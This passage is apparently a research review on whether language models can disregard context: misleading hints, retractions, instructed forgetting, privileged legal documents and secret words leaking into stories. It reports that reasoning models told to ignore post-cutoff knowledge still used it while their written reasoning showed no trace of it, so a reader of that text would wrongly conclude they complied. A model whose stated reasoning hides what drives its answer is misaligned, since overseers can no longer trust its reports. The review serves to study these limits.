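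Without that instruction, models made an accurate correction in 9.75% of cases and followed the false equations in 41.75%. With it, they made an accurate correction in 48.25% of cases, attempted a correction but left errors or introduced new ones in 34.75%, and attempted none in 17%. They still followed the false equations in 31% of cases.

The effect on final answers was smaller. The table covers only questions that each model had previously answered correctly, and the last column is calculated from the others.

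| Model | Nothing added | False equations | False equations and instruction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | none (worse) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 31% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% | none (worse) |
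| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% | none (slightly worse) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 21% |

At best, the instruction recovered just under a third of the lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 when they told a model that it could ignore irrelevant sentences. With the instruction, the smallest Llama attempted a correction about half the time, up from 2%, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong.

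For GPT-4o-mini, the study includes an instruction-only control, which many other studies lack. With no false equations in the prompt, the instruction to correct misinformation lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 96.1%, so 96.1% is the fair baseline for the instructed answers. Against that baseline, the false equations lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 12.4 points without the instruction. By this measure, the instruction removed a little over a third of their effect.

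The task was hard partly because the instruction didn't identify the false equation, so the model had to find the error, correct it and then use the correction. To separate these steps, Feng and colleagues wrote an accurate correction into the model's first line of reasoning and let it continue from there. Accuracy rose to about 71% for the 3B Llama and 77% for the 11B, but both had scored 88% with no false equations in the prompt. The false equations apparently still had some influence after the correction. The forced first line may also have reduced accuracy by itself, and a run with that line but no false equations would have tested this.

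Later corrections helped less. By then the model had written several steps based on the wrong equation, and those steps stayed in its context too. A bank that wants its model to ignore the parents' wealth should therefore say so before the model starts reasoning about the applicant.

The 31% figure shows that these 2024 models could fail even with an explicit instruction and the relevant knowledge. It is a poor estimate of how often a model released this autumn would fail, because current models are much more capable.

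### Are larger models harder to mislead?

The best evidence for optimism about newer models comes from Samsami and colleagues, who compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. They added a hint naming a wrong option to the questions in ten multiple-choice sets. On MMLU, a broad exam covering school and professional subjects, the hint cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68% to 14% and the 70B version's from 82% to 58%. In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on average.

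Two controls suggest that large models don't resist false hints simply by paying less attention to the prompt. When the hint named the right option, all the models scored close to 100% on most of the tests. When the prompt told them to choose a wrong answer, the 70B Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 18%, while the 8B still scored 43%. The larger Llama was therefore better at both following a real instruction and rejecting a false hint, which is promising for anyone who relies on telling models to disregard text. Google's Gemma models were an exception. At both sizes, they were bad at following the instruction to choose a wrong answer.

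However, the larger Llama resisted wrong hints only on questions it could already answer reliably. On SciQ, a set of easier science questions, a wrong hint lowered its accuracy from 97% to 93%. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 3% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and from 40% to zero on a set of maths problems, where the smaller model scored 6%. This fits ClashEval's finding that models resist better when they are confident. It also suggests that size helps mainly by giving a model more facts it is sure of.

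Other experiments found no consistent benefit from size. In the table above, the 3B and 11B Llamas lost a larger share of their accuracy to the false equations than the 1B did. In ClashEval, GPT-4o adopted false answers more often than Claude Sonnet, although GPT-4o placed higher in general rankings at the time.

Li and colleagues' *When Context Misleads*, the study of made-up scientific laws, found a slight trend in the opposite direction. Between the 0.6B and 14B versions of Qwen3, scores on a separate test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the share of answers that followed reality instead of the false law fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

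The difference probably comes from whether the model can learn anything from the false text. A bare hint contains nothing to learn, so the model can solve the problem and compare its answer with the hint. Larger models are better at learning from a consistent rule with examples, which works against them when the rule is false. Information about a real loan applicant is more like the rule, because a better model will identify more clearly how the parents' wealth bears on repayment.

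### Reasoning from a premise known to be false

A what-if question requires the reverse skill. The model must recognise that the premise is hypothetical, reason from it consistently even though it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, and drop it once the question is finished. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Under that premise, the answer is no, because a prime number is divisible only by itself and 1.

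A model reasoning from a counterfactual premise must still use some of what it knows. If asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it were in Rome, the model must override its knowledge that the tower is in Paris but keep its knowledge that Rome is in Italy. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, built questions with this structure. They varied which of the two linked facts the premise changed, and in some questions it changed neither. Those last questions come closest to testing disregard, since the model has to recognize that the premise is irrelevant and answer as usual. They report that leading models can struggle with counterfactual reasoning of this kind and that simple extra training may not fix it.

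In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 graded the answers on causal reasoning and on criteria written for each question. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GPT-5.4 may favour models from its own company, such as GPT-5.5, but its scores agreed fairly closely with human judgments.

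One of the faults they counted was premise drift, in which an answer departs from the what-if premise. It appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, those scoring below 60, and in 30.3% to 38.8% of the other models' weak answers. So models often fail to keep an imagined world separate from the real one, but missing causal links were a more common fault in every model.

Feng and colleagues found something similar with maths problems. In one condition, they told models to follow all the information given, including the false equations. The models did so 37.75% of the time, slightly less than with no instruction. They could not reliably reject or accept a false equation on request.

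Drift shows that a model's real-world knowledge can affect its answers about an imagined case. The reverse effect, in which the imagined case affects answers about the real world, matters more for instructions to disregard information. Wang and colleagues grade only one answer to each question, so their scores can't measure this effect. A simple test would follow each what-if question with a factual one on the same subject, and compare the answer with that of a copy of the model that was not given the premise.

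### Acting as if the outcome were unknown

Researchers face a version of the bank's problem when they test how well a model predicts events. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so some use past events and tell the model to ignore how they turned out. Nobody can simply delete the unwanted knowledge, because it is in the model's weights rather than its context.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One set of questions was settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other set was settled after all the training data ended, so the models could not have seen them. The researchers prompted the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date earlier than any of the outcomes.

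They graded forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, a model should score about the same on both sets, but it closed 48% of the gap between the two scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes more thoroughly.

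Human forecasters on the site did almost equally well on the two sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. But people forecast each question soon after it opened, whereas a model that really reasoned from January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead for the first set and at least two years ahead for the second. It should do somewhat worse on the second set even if it followed the instruction perfectly.

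A comparison between two models avoids that objection. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran later, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both models' training data ended, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions seems to come from outcomes in its training data. Some leakage did occur, although the 52% figure may be somewhat too high.

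When answering directly, models trained specifically to reason had larger remaining gaps than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064). Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't close either gap. Yet when the reasoning models were given the cutoff instruction and asked to reason step by step, 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Someone who checked only that text would have concluded that the models had followed the instruction.

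### Forgetting a fact but keeping its consequences

A second study suggests where such leaks come from. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their memory ended on a certain date, then asked them three kinds of question. Some were directly about a fact that later changed, such as who the US president is. Some were about the meaning of a word that later gained a new one, such as "TikTok". Others were about something that a later event affected, but didn't mention the event. For example, a model told that its memory ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic.

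The prompts worked about 82.5% of the time for direct facts, 70% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences, averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. The test for word meanings was lenient, because a definition counted as a success if it moved at all closer to the older meaning.

Reasoning models did far better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Reasoning models leaked more in the forecasting study, but the tasks differ. In the Olympics question, a model can work out that the pandemic caused the delay, remove the pandemic, and choose 2020 from two options. A forecast is a probability, and knowing the outcome can raise it from 60% to 90% without any identifiable step that the model could remove.

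The bank's decision is more like the forecast. The bank asks its model whether to approve the loan, not the direct question of whether the parents are rich, and the parents' wealth can make a short work history or small savings look less worrying. That is also why it is so hard for a model to say what it would have decided without some fact.

The percentages themselves don't apply to text in the context. A famous election result may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, while the sentence about the parents appears once and the bank can quote it in the instruction, which should make it easier to ignore. But the knowledge-conflict experiments show that text in the context often overrides what a model has learned, so the sentence starts with a good deal of influence.

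## Retracted and superseded facts

In most knowledge-conflict experiments, the context doesn't identify the false statement as false, but real documents often contain corrections. In the loan file, the credit agency reports a missed payment on page four and takes it back on page eleven. This is a retraction, which withdraws a claim without replacing it. The change in the applicant's salary from $48,000 to $55,000 is an update, which replaces one value with another.

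A model can handle an update by finding the new value and using it, but a retraction provides no new value. If a bank's file on a borrower reports a missed payment and later retracts it, the missed payment may already have affected how the model read the pages in between. The bank wants the assessment the model would have given if the file had never mentioned a missed payment. Most experiments on language models test updates, probably because a question about the current value has one right answer and is easy to score.

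### Corrected misinformation in people

Psychologists have studied retractions since the 1980s, often with a story about a warehouse fire. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read short reports about such a fire. An early one said that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked what might have caused the fire's toxic fumes, many readers still mentioned the paint. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

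These readers had not simply missed the correction. In an earlier study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, which used the same kind of story, about 30% of participants kept relying on the misinformation, and 97% of those participants correctly recalled that it had been withdrawn. So people can know that a claim is wrong and still use it to explain something else.

Johnson and Seifert found that correcting a story about a fire worked much better when the correction offered another cause, such as arson. A retraction alone leaves a gap in the story, and readers seem to fill it with the old explanation. For people, an update that replaces a fact can be easier to follow than a retraction that only withdraws it.

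The effect doesn't always occur. In later experiments, researchers told people that a man had kicked his dog in the head and then withdrew the claim. Their impression of him still suffered in one experiment but recovered completely in two others. Some readers don't believe corrections, and those who do believe them rely less on the withdrawn claim. There could also be reason to doubt a retraction in a model's context, for example if the applicant wrote it instead of the credit agency.

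The closest parallel in language models is the maths experiment by Feng and colleagues. Models that began by correcting a false equation still solved fewer problems than models that never saw it. Most other published tests check whether the model gives the current value, but not whether the old one affects a further conclusion.

### Forty-six values that keep changing

Wang and Sun adapted a classic memory test for proactive interference, which is when older values of something cause errors in recalling its newest value. The model reads a stream of word pairs, each made up of a category, called a key, and its value. Each new value for a key replaces the last one. At the end, the model has to give the latest value for every key.

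Their small example has three keys with four values each:

| Key | First value | Second value | Third value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover | plunger | ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine | plain | valley | dune |

The stream mixes the keys together, so the model reads Braque, then hook remover, then Pollock, then moraine. The right answer is seascape, hammer and dune. The real test used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each. With 400 values per key, the model reads 18,400 pairs, but the answer depends on only 46 of them.

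Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per key)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. Under this rule, accuracy falls by as many percentage points between 10 and 20 updates as between 100 and 200. Medium-sized and large models started at 100% accuracy. By 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero, while the large ones were still fairly accurate. In comparable experiments on people, accuracy falls at first and then levels off.

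Most wrong answers were old values of the right key. At low loads, they were usually the value just before the latest one. As the load increased, models gave much earlier values, and at the highest loads they increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the stream.

More updates also make the prompt longer, which could hurt accuracy by itself. To test this, Wang and Sun kept the stream at the same length, with 46 keys and either 125 or 350 updates per key, and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and scored below 5% with all 46. Length can't explain that drop, but neither can the number of old values, which also stayed the same. The test therefore shows mainly that reporting many keys at once is hard.

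A later experiment in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a better control. They repeatedly changed the value of one variable and compared the results with those from prompts of the same length in which it never changed. GPT-4o and two open models with about 70 billion parameters each made errors after 64 old values but answered every matched prompt correctly. On easier versions, the small Qwen2.5-7B failed 333 times, and 331 of those wrong answers were old values of the right variable. The old values themselves therefore caused the errors.

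### Orders to forget

Wang and Sun also inserted instructions into the stream. One was to forget all previous updates to a named key, and another was to pay close attention to what followed. At 100 updates per key, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them.

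In one version, the instruction to disregard earlier updates came 120 updates before the end. Spread over 46 keys, that leaves two or three values per key, which the medium-sized and large models could handle without errors. About three keys would by chance have had no later value, so a model that fully followed the instruction should have scored about 93%. At high loads, the models scored far below this.

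The made-up exchange that presented the earlier updates as a finished task worked better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates about as well as it normally handled 30 to 45. But the exchange reduced the influence of everything before it, including information the model might still need. A bank couldn't use it to make the model disregard one missed payment while still using the rest of the file.

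### Do larger models cope better?

Wang and Sun gave each model one score for its accuracy across all loads. Among 30 open models, size predicted this score but maximum context length did not, and the two together explained only 26% of the variation. Wang and Sun suggest that larger networks have more capacity to keep similar items apart. Models that activate only part of their network for each token did worse than expected from their total size, which fits that explanation.

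Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models with the same kind of stream and found no significant link between model size and recall of the latest value. This is weak evidence that size doesn't help, because their size figures are poor. Companies don't publish the size of most commercial models, and the study lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2,500 billion parameters each, even though mini and nano are smaller versions of GPT-5.

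In the main comparison, which doesn't depend on those estimates, every model read the same streams, but some questions asked for the first value of each key and others for the latest. With three values per key, models averaged about 94% on both. With 300, they recalled 24.6% of the first values but about 3% of the latest ones. All 39 models did better overall on first values. People usually show the reverse, since new information tends to disrupt their memory of old information more than old disrupts new.

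When models failed to give a key's latest value, they gave another of its values in 56.1% of cases and no value in 42.5%. They almost never invented a value. More than 97% of all wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

Chattaraj and Raj also conclude that reasoning models are good at recalling first values but bad at tracking the latest ones. Their score adds up accuracy over a logarithmic scale:

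score = ∫ accuracy d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

N is the number of values per key, and a perfect model scores about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values but 22.0 on latest ones. If straight lines connect the tested points, a model would score 22.0 by answering everything correctly with three values per key and nothing correctly with ten or more. A drop that sudden looks more like the result of running out of room to answer or misreading the question than of gradual interference. In Wang and Sun's tests, some reasoning models did use up their output limit before finishing.

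Models also differed widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost the same on first values (178.4) as on latest ones (170.3), so whatever makes transformers favour early text doesn't make all of them fail at this task.

### One old value, marked as out of date

Guo and colleagues' dialogues about personal preferences are closer to ordinary corrections. In one, a user says that visual learning works best for them, later switches to reading, and near the end mentions that visual learning was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the user's latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading".

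The researchers varied that late message in 600 dialogues. One version repeated the old choice without clearly saying that it was out of date, so a model might reasonably have taken the message as a change of mind. Another said that the choice was no longer current. The last replaced the mention with neutral text of the same length.

| Late message | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B gave old value | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o gave old value |
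|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old choice | 12.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 19.0% |
| Says it is no longer current | 62.5% | 25.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text | 62.3% | 17.0% | 95.0% | 2.8% |

The bottom row is only a partial blinded baseline because it removes the late mention of the old choice but keeps the user's original statement of it in the dialogue. Telling Qwen that the old choice was out of date gave the same accuracy as removing the mention, but Qwen gave the old answer 8.5 points more often. GPT-4o did slightly better when told that the choice no longer applied than when given neutral text.

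Position mattered for the small model too. Qwen gave the old value in 14.8% of dialogues when the notice came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and in 36.7% when the same notice came 2 to 8 messages before it. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either case.

They also added an instruction to the question, saying that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates. When the dialogue already contained the notice, this cut Qwen's accuracy from 62.5% to 39.2%. In dialogues with no late mention to ignore, the instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so most of the drop came from combining it with the late mention and the notice. GPT-4o improved slightly, from 98.5% to 99.3%. Repeating an instruction to disregard something apparently hurt Qwen but not GPT-4o, though both models are old.

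### Newer models on long records

Guo and colleagues then tested newer models with many more old identifiers. A record, such as a meeting-room booking, had 256 old identifiers before its current one, and a later message marked one of the old ones as obsolete. GPT-4o gave an old identifier in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both using longer reasoning, got all 36 right. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34 right.

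GPT-5 got a perfect result in this test but scored only 99.2 out of about 188 on latest values in the 39-model comparison. It had to give 46 values at once in the comparison and only one here. Guo and colleagues also set GPT-5 to a medium level of reasoning. The contrast suggests that a capable model can find one current value among hundreds of old ones, and that much of the difficulty in the comparison comes from having to do so for 46 keys in one answer.

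The most striking failures they report involve even newer models. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software files between 16 slots. Each operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots. The task is to identify what one slot holds at the end, ignoring operations marked as aborted or as belonging to a test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached its output limit on nine others. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents.

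These errors don't show that the models failed to disregard old values. The answer doesn't appear on any line of the log, so a model has to trace the parcel through hundreds of moves, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. In an error that the researchers examined closely, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then picked the wrong slot. Its wrong answers named parcels that had been in the slot earlier, but almost any wrong answer would, because with only 16 parcels and so many moves, nearly every parcel will have passed through nearly every slot.

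A small follow-up is more relevant. On four of these logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong. It got all four right when the researchers deleted the moves that didn't affect the answer, and also when they kept those moves but marked them as cancelled. A larger version stopped early when the researchers' credits ran out, but all 18 answers that came back were correct, 8 with the moves deleted and 10 with them marked as cancelled. On this evidence, the model could ignore clearly labelled lines as well as if they had been deleted. But the cases are few, and a label on every cancelled line is much easier to follow than a retraction seven pages later.

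In another part of the study, models had to book venues or schedule sessions from a history of 24 or 96 directives, some of which explicitly withdrew earlier ones. A withdrawal cancelled everything that the named directive had changed, so the model had to work out which requirements were still in force. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave the best possible answer in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Their other answers were cut off, badly formatted or missing. No readable answer relied on a requirement that no longer applied.

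This is the best published evidence that recent models can obey retractions. However, the test makes this fairly easy, because its rules specify exactly what a withdrawal does and the remaining directives always determine a single best action. The warehouse story has no such rules, and it leaves the reader to explain the fumes even though the closet was empty.

### Requests to forget in conversation

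*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* tested models on a set of dialogues called ICF-Bench. Models with better recall when there was nothing to forget were not necessarily better at forgetting. Longer contexts had different effects in different kinds of dialogue, so shortening the conversation isn't a general fix.

Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 783 of the benchmark's items about changing preferences. It answered 69.3% correctly in its own words and 70.9% correctly in a multiple-choice version. But it gave an old preference in 82.1% of its written errors, compared with 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors, so a multiple-choice test can obscure why a model fails. The 82.1% is approximate because GPT-4o labelled many of the written answers.

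When Qwen was told to forget something, an automatic check flagged 918 of its 933 responses for reusing the content. The researchers warn that the check makes mistakes. It also flags replies that repeat the content and then promise to keep it private, which seems fair because the instruction was to forget it.

Models can also follow a correction less well as a session goes on. *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) tested how well models followed a user's correction while translating, summarising or writing. After the user made two further corrections, every model followed the first one significantly less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at following a correction straight away but got much worse on all three tasks, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B declined less. The bank can't assume that a model told about a retraction early in a long session will still follow it at the end.

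ForgetBench's *Benchmark // Instructed Forgetting* (2026) reports June 2026 results for newer models. On its main score, which combines forgetting with staying useful, GPT-5.5 came last of ten models with 64.0 out of 100, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2. On a separate score for not leaking the forgotten item, GPT-5.5 came first with 89.5 and Fable 5 came last with 23.7. The main test has only 42 items and is graded by AI judges, so small gaps mean little, but this reversal is too large to dismiss. It shows how much a model's ranking depends on what counts as forgetting.

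### Memory for many items or obedience to one correction?

Someone who defends relying on instructions could reasonably argue that Wang and Sun's test has little to do with the loan file. Banks don't ask a model to track 46 salaries through hundreds of changes. Failing at that shows a limit on keeping many similar items apart, which people also have, and is weak evidence about whether a model can obey a single clear correction.

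The results mostly support this objection. Accuracy falls to zero at 400 updates, but that gives little reason to expect failure after one. With three values per key, even the average across 39 models was about 94%. When Guo and colleagues' dialogues contained a single old preference and a late message saying it was out of date, GPT-4o answered 117 of 120 correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 96. An error rate of one in five would be too high for a bank, but Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. Newer reasoning models handled 256 old values of one item and long lists of withdrawn directives.

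The objection doesn't explain why the models gained almost nothing from being told to forget. Obeying that instruction would have made a very hard task easy, so the models were limited in their ability to act on it as well as in their memory. Those tests ended in May 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test of the instruction to forget with the reasoning models that did well in 2026. The newest systems in these studies include GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and none of the studies covers the models released this autumn.

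Nearly all of these experiments test only whether the model can give the current value, so better scores wouldn't show whether the old value still affects its judgments. The people who still blamed the paint knew that the closet was empty. Similarly, a model could state the salary as $55,000 and still assess the applicant a little more harshly for having read $48,000 first.

The bank could check this by comparing the log odds of approval for the full file with those for a copy that gives only the $55,000 salary. For the missed payment, it would need a file with neither the report nor the retraction, one with the report alone, and one with both. It should also test the retraction alone, because a letter saying that the applicant did not miss a payment may raise doubts even if nobody had reported one.

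## Privileged and secret text: influence without quotation

Unlike an out-of-date salary, a privileged document, such as a lawyer's candid advice to a client, is usually accurate. It can be the most useful document the other side reads, but the other side isn't allowed to use it. The parents' wealth in the loan file is similar, since it is also accurate and useful but off limits. US courts have developed detailed rules for what happens when a privileged document reaches the wrong people, and those rules rely little on anyone's ability to ignore it.

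### What a recipient has to do

In discovery, the two sides of a US lawsuit give each other their relevant documents. A large case can involve millions of them, and some privileged ones are sent by mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court (2006) amended the federal civil rules to add a procedure for getting these back, called a clawback. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the sender notifies the recipient that a document is privileged. The recipient must then promptly return, sequester (lock away) or destroy it and any copies, and must not use or disclose the information until the claim is resolved. A recipient who has already passed the document on must take reasonable steps to retrieve it.

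Under the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2019-3* (2019), lawyers who know, or reasonably should know, that someone sent them a document by mistake must promptly tell the sender. This ethical duty can begin before the lawyer receives any notice, because the sender may be unaware of the mistake.

The law therefore restricts both possession and use, so promising to ignore the document isn't enough. But some recipients read the document before they learn that it is privileged. Sidley's *October's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) describes a Mississippi case in which a company had locked away 16 disputed documents and wanted to reread them to argue that they weren't privileged. The judge refused, and also barred the company from using anything it had learned by reading them earlier. The second order is an instruction to disregard information, since a court can't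 remove it from a lawyer's memory.

### United States v. McDermott

A careless sender can lose the privilege. Under Rule 502(b) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), a sender who inadvertently discloses privileged text in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency keeps the privilege if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. A judge can also order in advance that disclosures in a case won't forfeit the privilege, however little care the sender takes.

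In *United States of America v. Max McDermott* (August 2026), Judge Arun Subramanian applied Rule 502(b) to more than 5,400 documents. Arena, a group of investment companies, had lent McDermott $10 million for his real estate businesses and later accused him of misusing it. In December 2024 Arena voluntarily gave federal prosecutors about 22,000 documents. Its lawyers had searched for terms that suggest privilege, but they told their contractor to treat a document as not privileged if it also contained one of seven other terms, such as McDermott's name. They meant to let through letters between the two sides, but the filter also let through Arena's private emails with its lawyers about McDermott, whom it had been suing for over two years.

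One of the lawyers asked for a sample of 50 documents as a check. About 24% of the full set was privileged, so a random sample should have contained around 12 privileged documents, and the chance of it containing none is roughly one in a million. Either nobody looked at the sample or whoever looked didn't recognize the privileged documents in it.

Prosecutors charged McDermott in September 2025 and gave him the documents. Arena learned of the problem only in February 2026, after McDermott asked about using eleven of them in a civil case. It sent a clawback letter within a day. Subramanian ruled that the letter came too late because Arena had failed to take reasonable precautions earlier. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather and the plane but never looks inside the parachute pack.

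The opinion doesn't mention AI, but its timeline shows when an instruction to disregard a document would usually come. For more than a year, nobody told the recipients that anything in the files was privileged. If a model had summarized the files in January 2026, its summaries would already have drawn on the privileged emails by the time the clawback letter arrived. Six months after the letter, the court decided that the privilege was gone.

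### Documents already in an AI tool

In *A.I. Protective Orders Are Becoming Routine* (2026), Berman asks how a recipient can "return, sequester, or destroy" a privileged document that it has already uploaded to its AI. Berman leaves the question open and lists recent court orders meant to prevent the problem.

Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reproduce one of these, from a Colorado case called *Morgan v. V2X*. It allows the parties to put confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract forbids training on it, limits disclosure to third parties, and lets the parties delete it on request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (2026), went further and barred both sides from putting any discovery documents, confidential or not, into open AI tools, meaning public ones that may learn from what users submit. The defendants had argued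 that nobody can in practice claw back a document once a tool has trained on it. The plaintiffs called this speculative but never directly answered it.

That argument applies to training, which is separate from answering a question. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* (2026) explains that a model's weights stay the same when someone submits a query. Even if the provider later trains on the text, a document that appears only once probably can't be recovered from the model. The association expects many disputes to depend on the chat log instead. How long a provider keeps a log can depend on the product. Anthropic, for example, lets commercial customers choose to have their inputs discarded immediately, but it may keep consumers' conversations for up to five years unless they opt out of training. A court can also order a provider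 to preserve logs it would normally delete.

All of this concerns where copies of the document end up, and little of it addresses what a model wrote while the document was in its context. The closest advice comes from the National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026), which recommends asking whether a provider deletes derivative data as well as the files. FRB Law's *The Duty That Shall Not Be Named* argues that nearly every published opinion on AI ethics considers only the lawyer who uses the tool and overlooks the opponent whose documents go into it.

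Suppose a lawyer uses a secure tool with the right contract terms. A clawback letter arrives, and the lawyer locks away the memo, tells the model to ignore it, and carries on in the same conversation. Even though the provider isn't training on the memo and nobody outside the firm can see it, the lawyer has still broken the rule if the memo affects what the model writes next.

### A secret word and a story

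Holtzman and West tested whether a model can have text in its context without using it, though their text was a single secret word rather than a memo. They told the model not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model, the reader, then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to choose which one went with a given word. The reader was usually a copy of the model that wrote the stories, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

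The 15 secret words, which included "violin", "justice" and "invoice", gave 105 pairs of stories. For each pair, the researchers asked about both words and showed the stories in both orders, for 420 trials per model. They needed both orders because some readers strongly tended to pick whichever story came first.

No story contained its secret word, but many were easy to match to it. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a woman finding an old stringed instrument and drawing a bow across it. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word, without a list of options. It named Opus's word in 14 of 30 attempts.

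The table gives the percentage of trials in which the reader chose correctly. In the second column, the model had stricter instructions to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the word.

| Model | Story, told to keep the word secret | Story, told to avoid all associations | Essay, told to keep the word secret | Short joke, told to keep the word secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
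| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

The same model writes both stories in a pair under the same instruction, so a general effect of the instruction's wording can't help the reader tell them apart.

The evidence is weaker than 420 independent trials would provide. Each model wrote only 15 stories per condition, so each story appears in 56 trials, and a single revealing one can raise the score noticeably. The significance tests still treat every trial as independent. But the result holds up with other words. With 15 random common nouns, readers matched the stories of the same four models between 60% and 70% of the time.

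When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, readers were right 97 to 100% of the time for every model in the table except Opus. Ordering the model to keep the word secret lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, which removed roughly half of the readers' accuracy above chance. For Opus, readers were right 78% of the time with or without the order.

Readers also did better for every model when the secret was in the user's message rather than in the operator's standing instructions, and DeepSeek's score rose to 94%. This is a problem for lawyers, who often paste or upload documents into the conversation.

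Larger models leaked more. Stories by the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed no leakage, while those by the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. But by default, each model also read its own stories. If that was the case here, the small models may have scored low because they were poor at detecting leaks.

### Telling the model to stay away from the word

Under the stricter instruction, most readers did much worse than chance. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The reader tended to choose the other story because this one seemed to have little to do with patience.

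A score of 8.8% contains as much information as one of 91.2%, since anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the answers. The stricter instruction made GPT-5.4's secrets far easier to detect, as measured by distance from 50%. The same was true of Sonnet and of two models tested separately, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models overcorrected; only DeepSeek ended up close to 50%.

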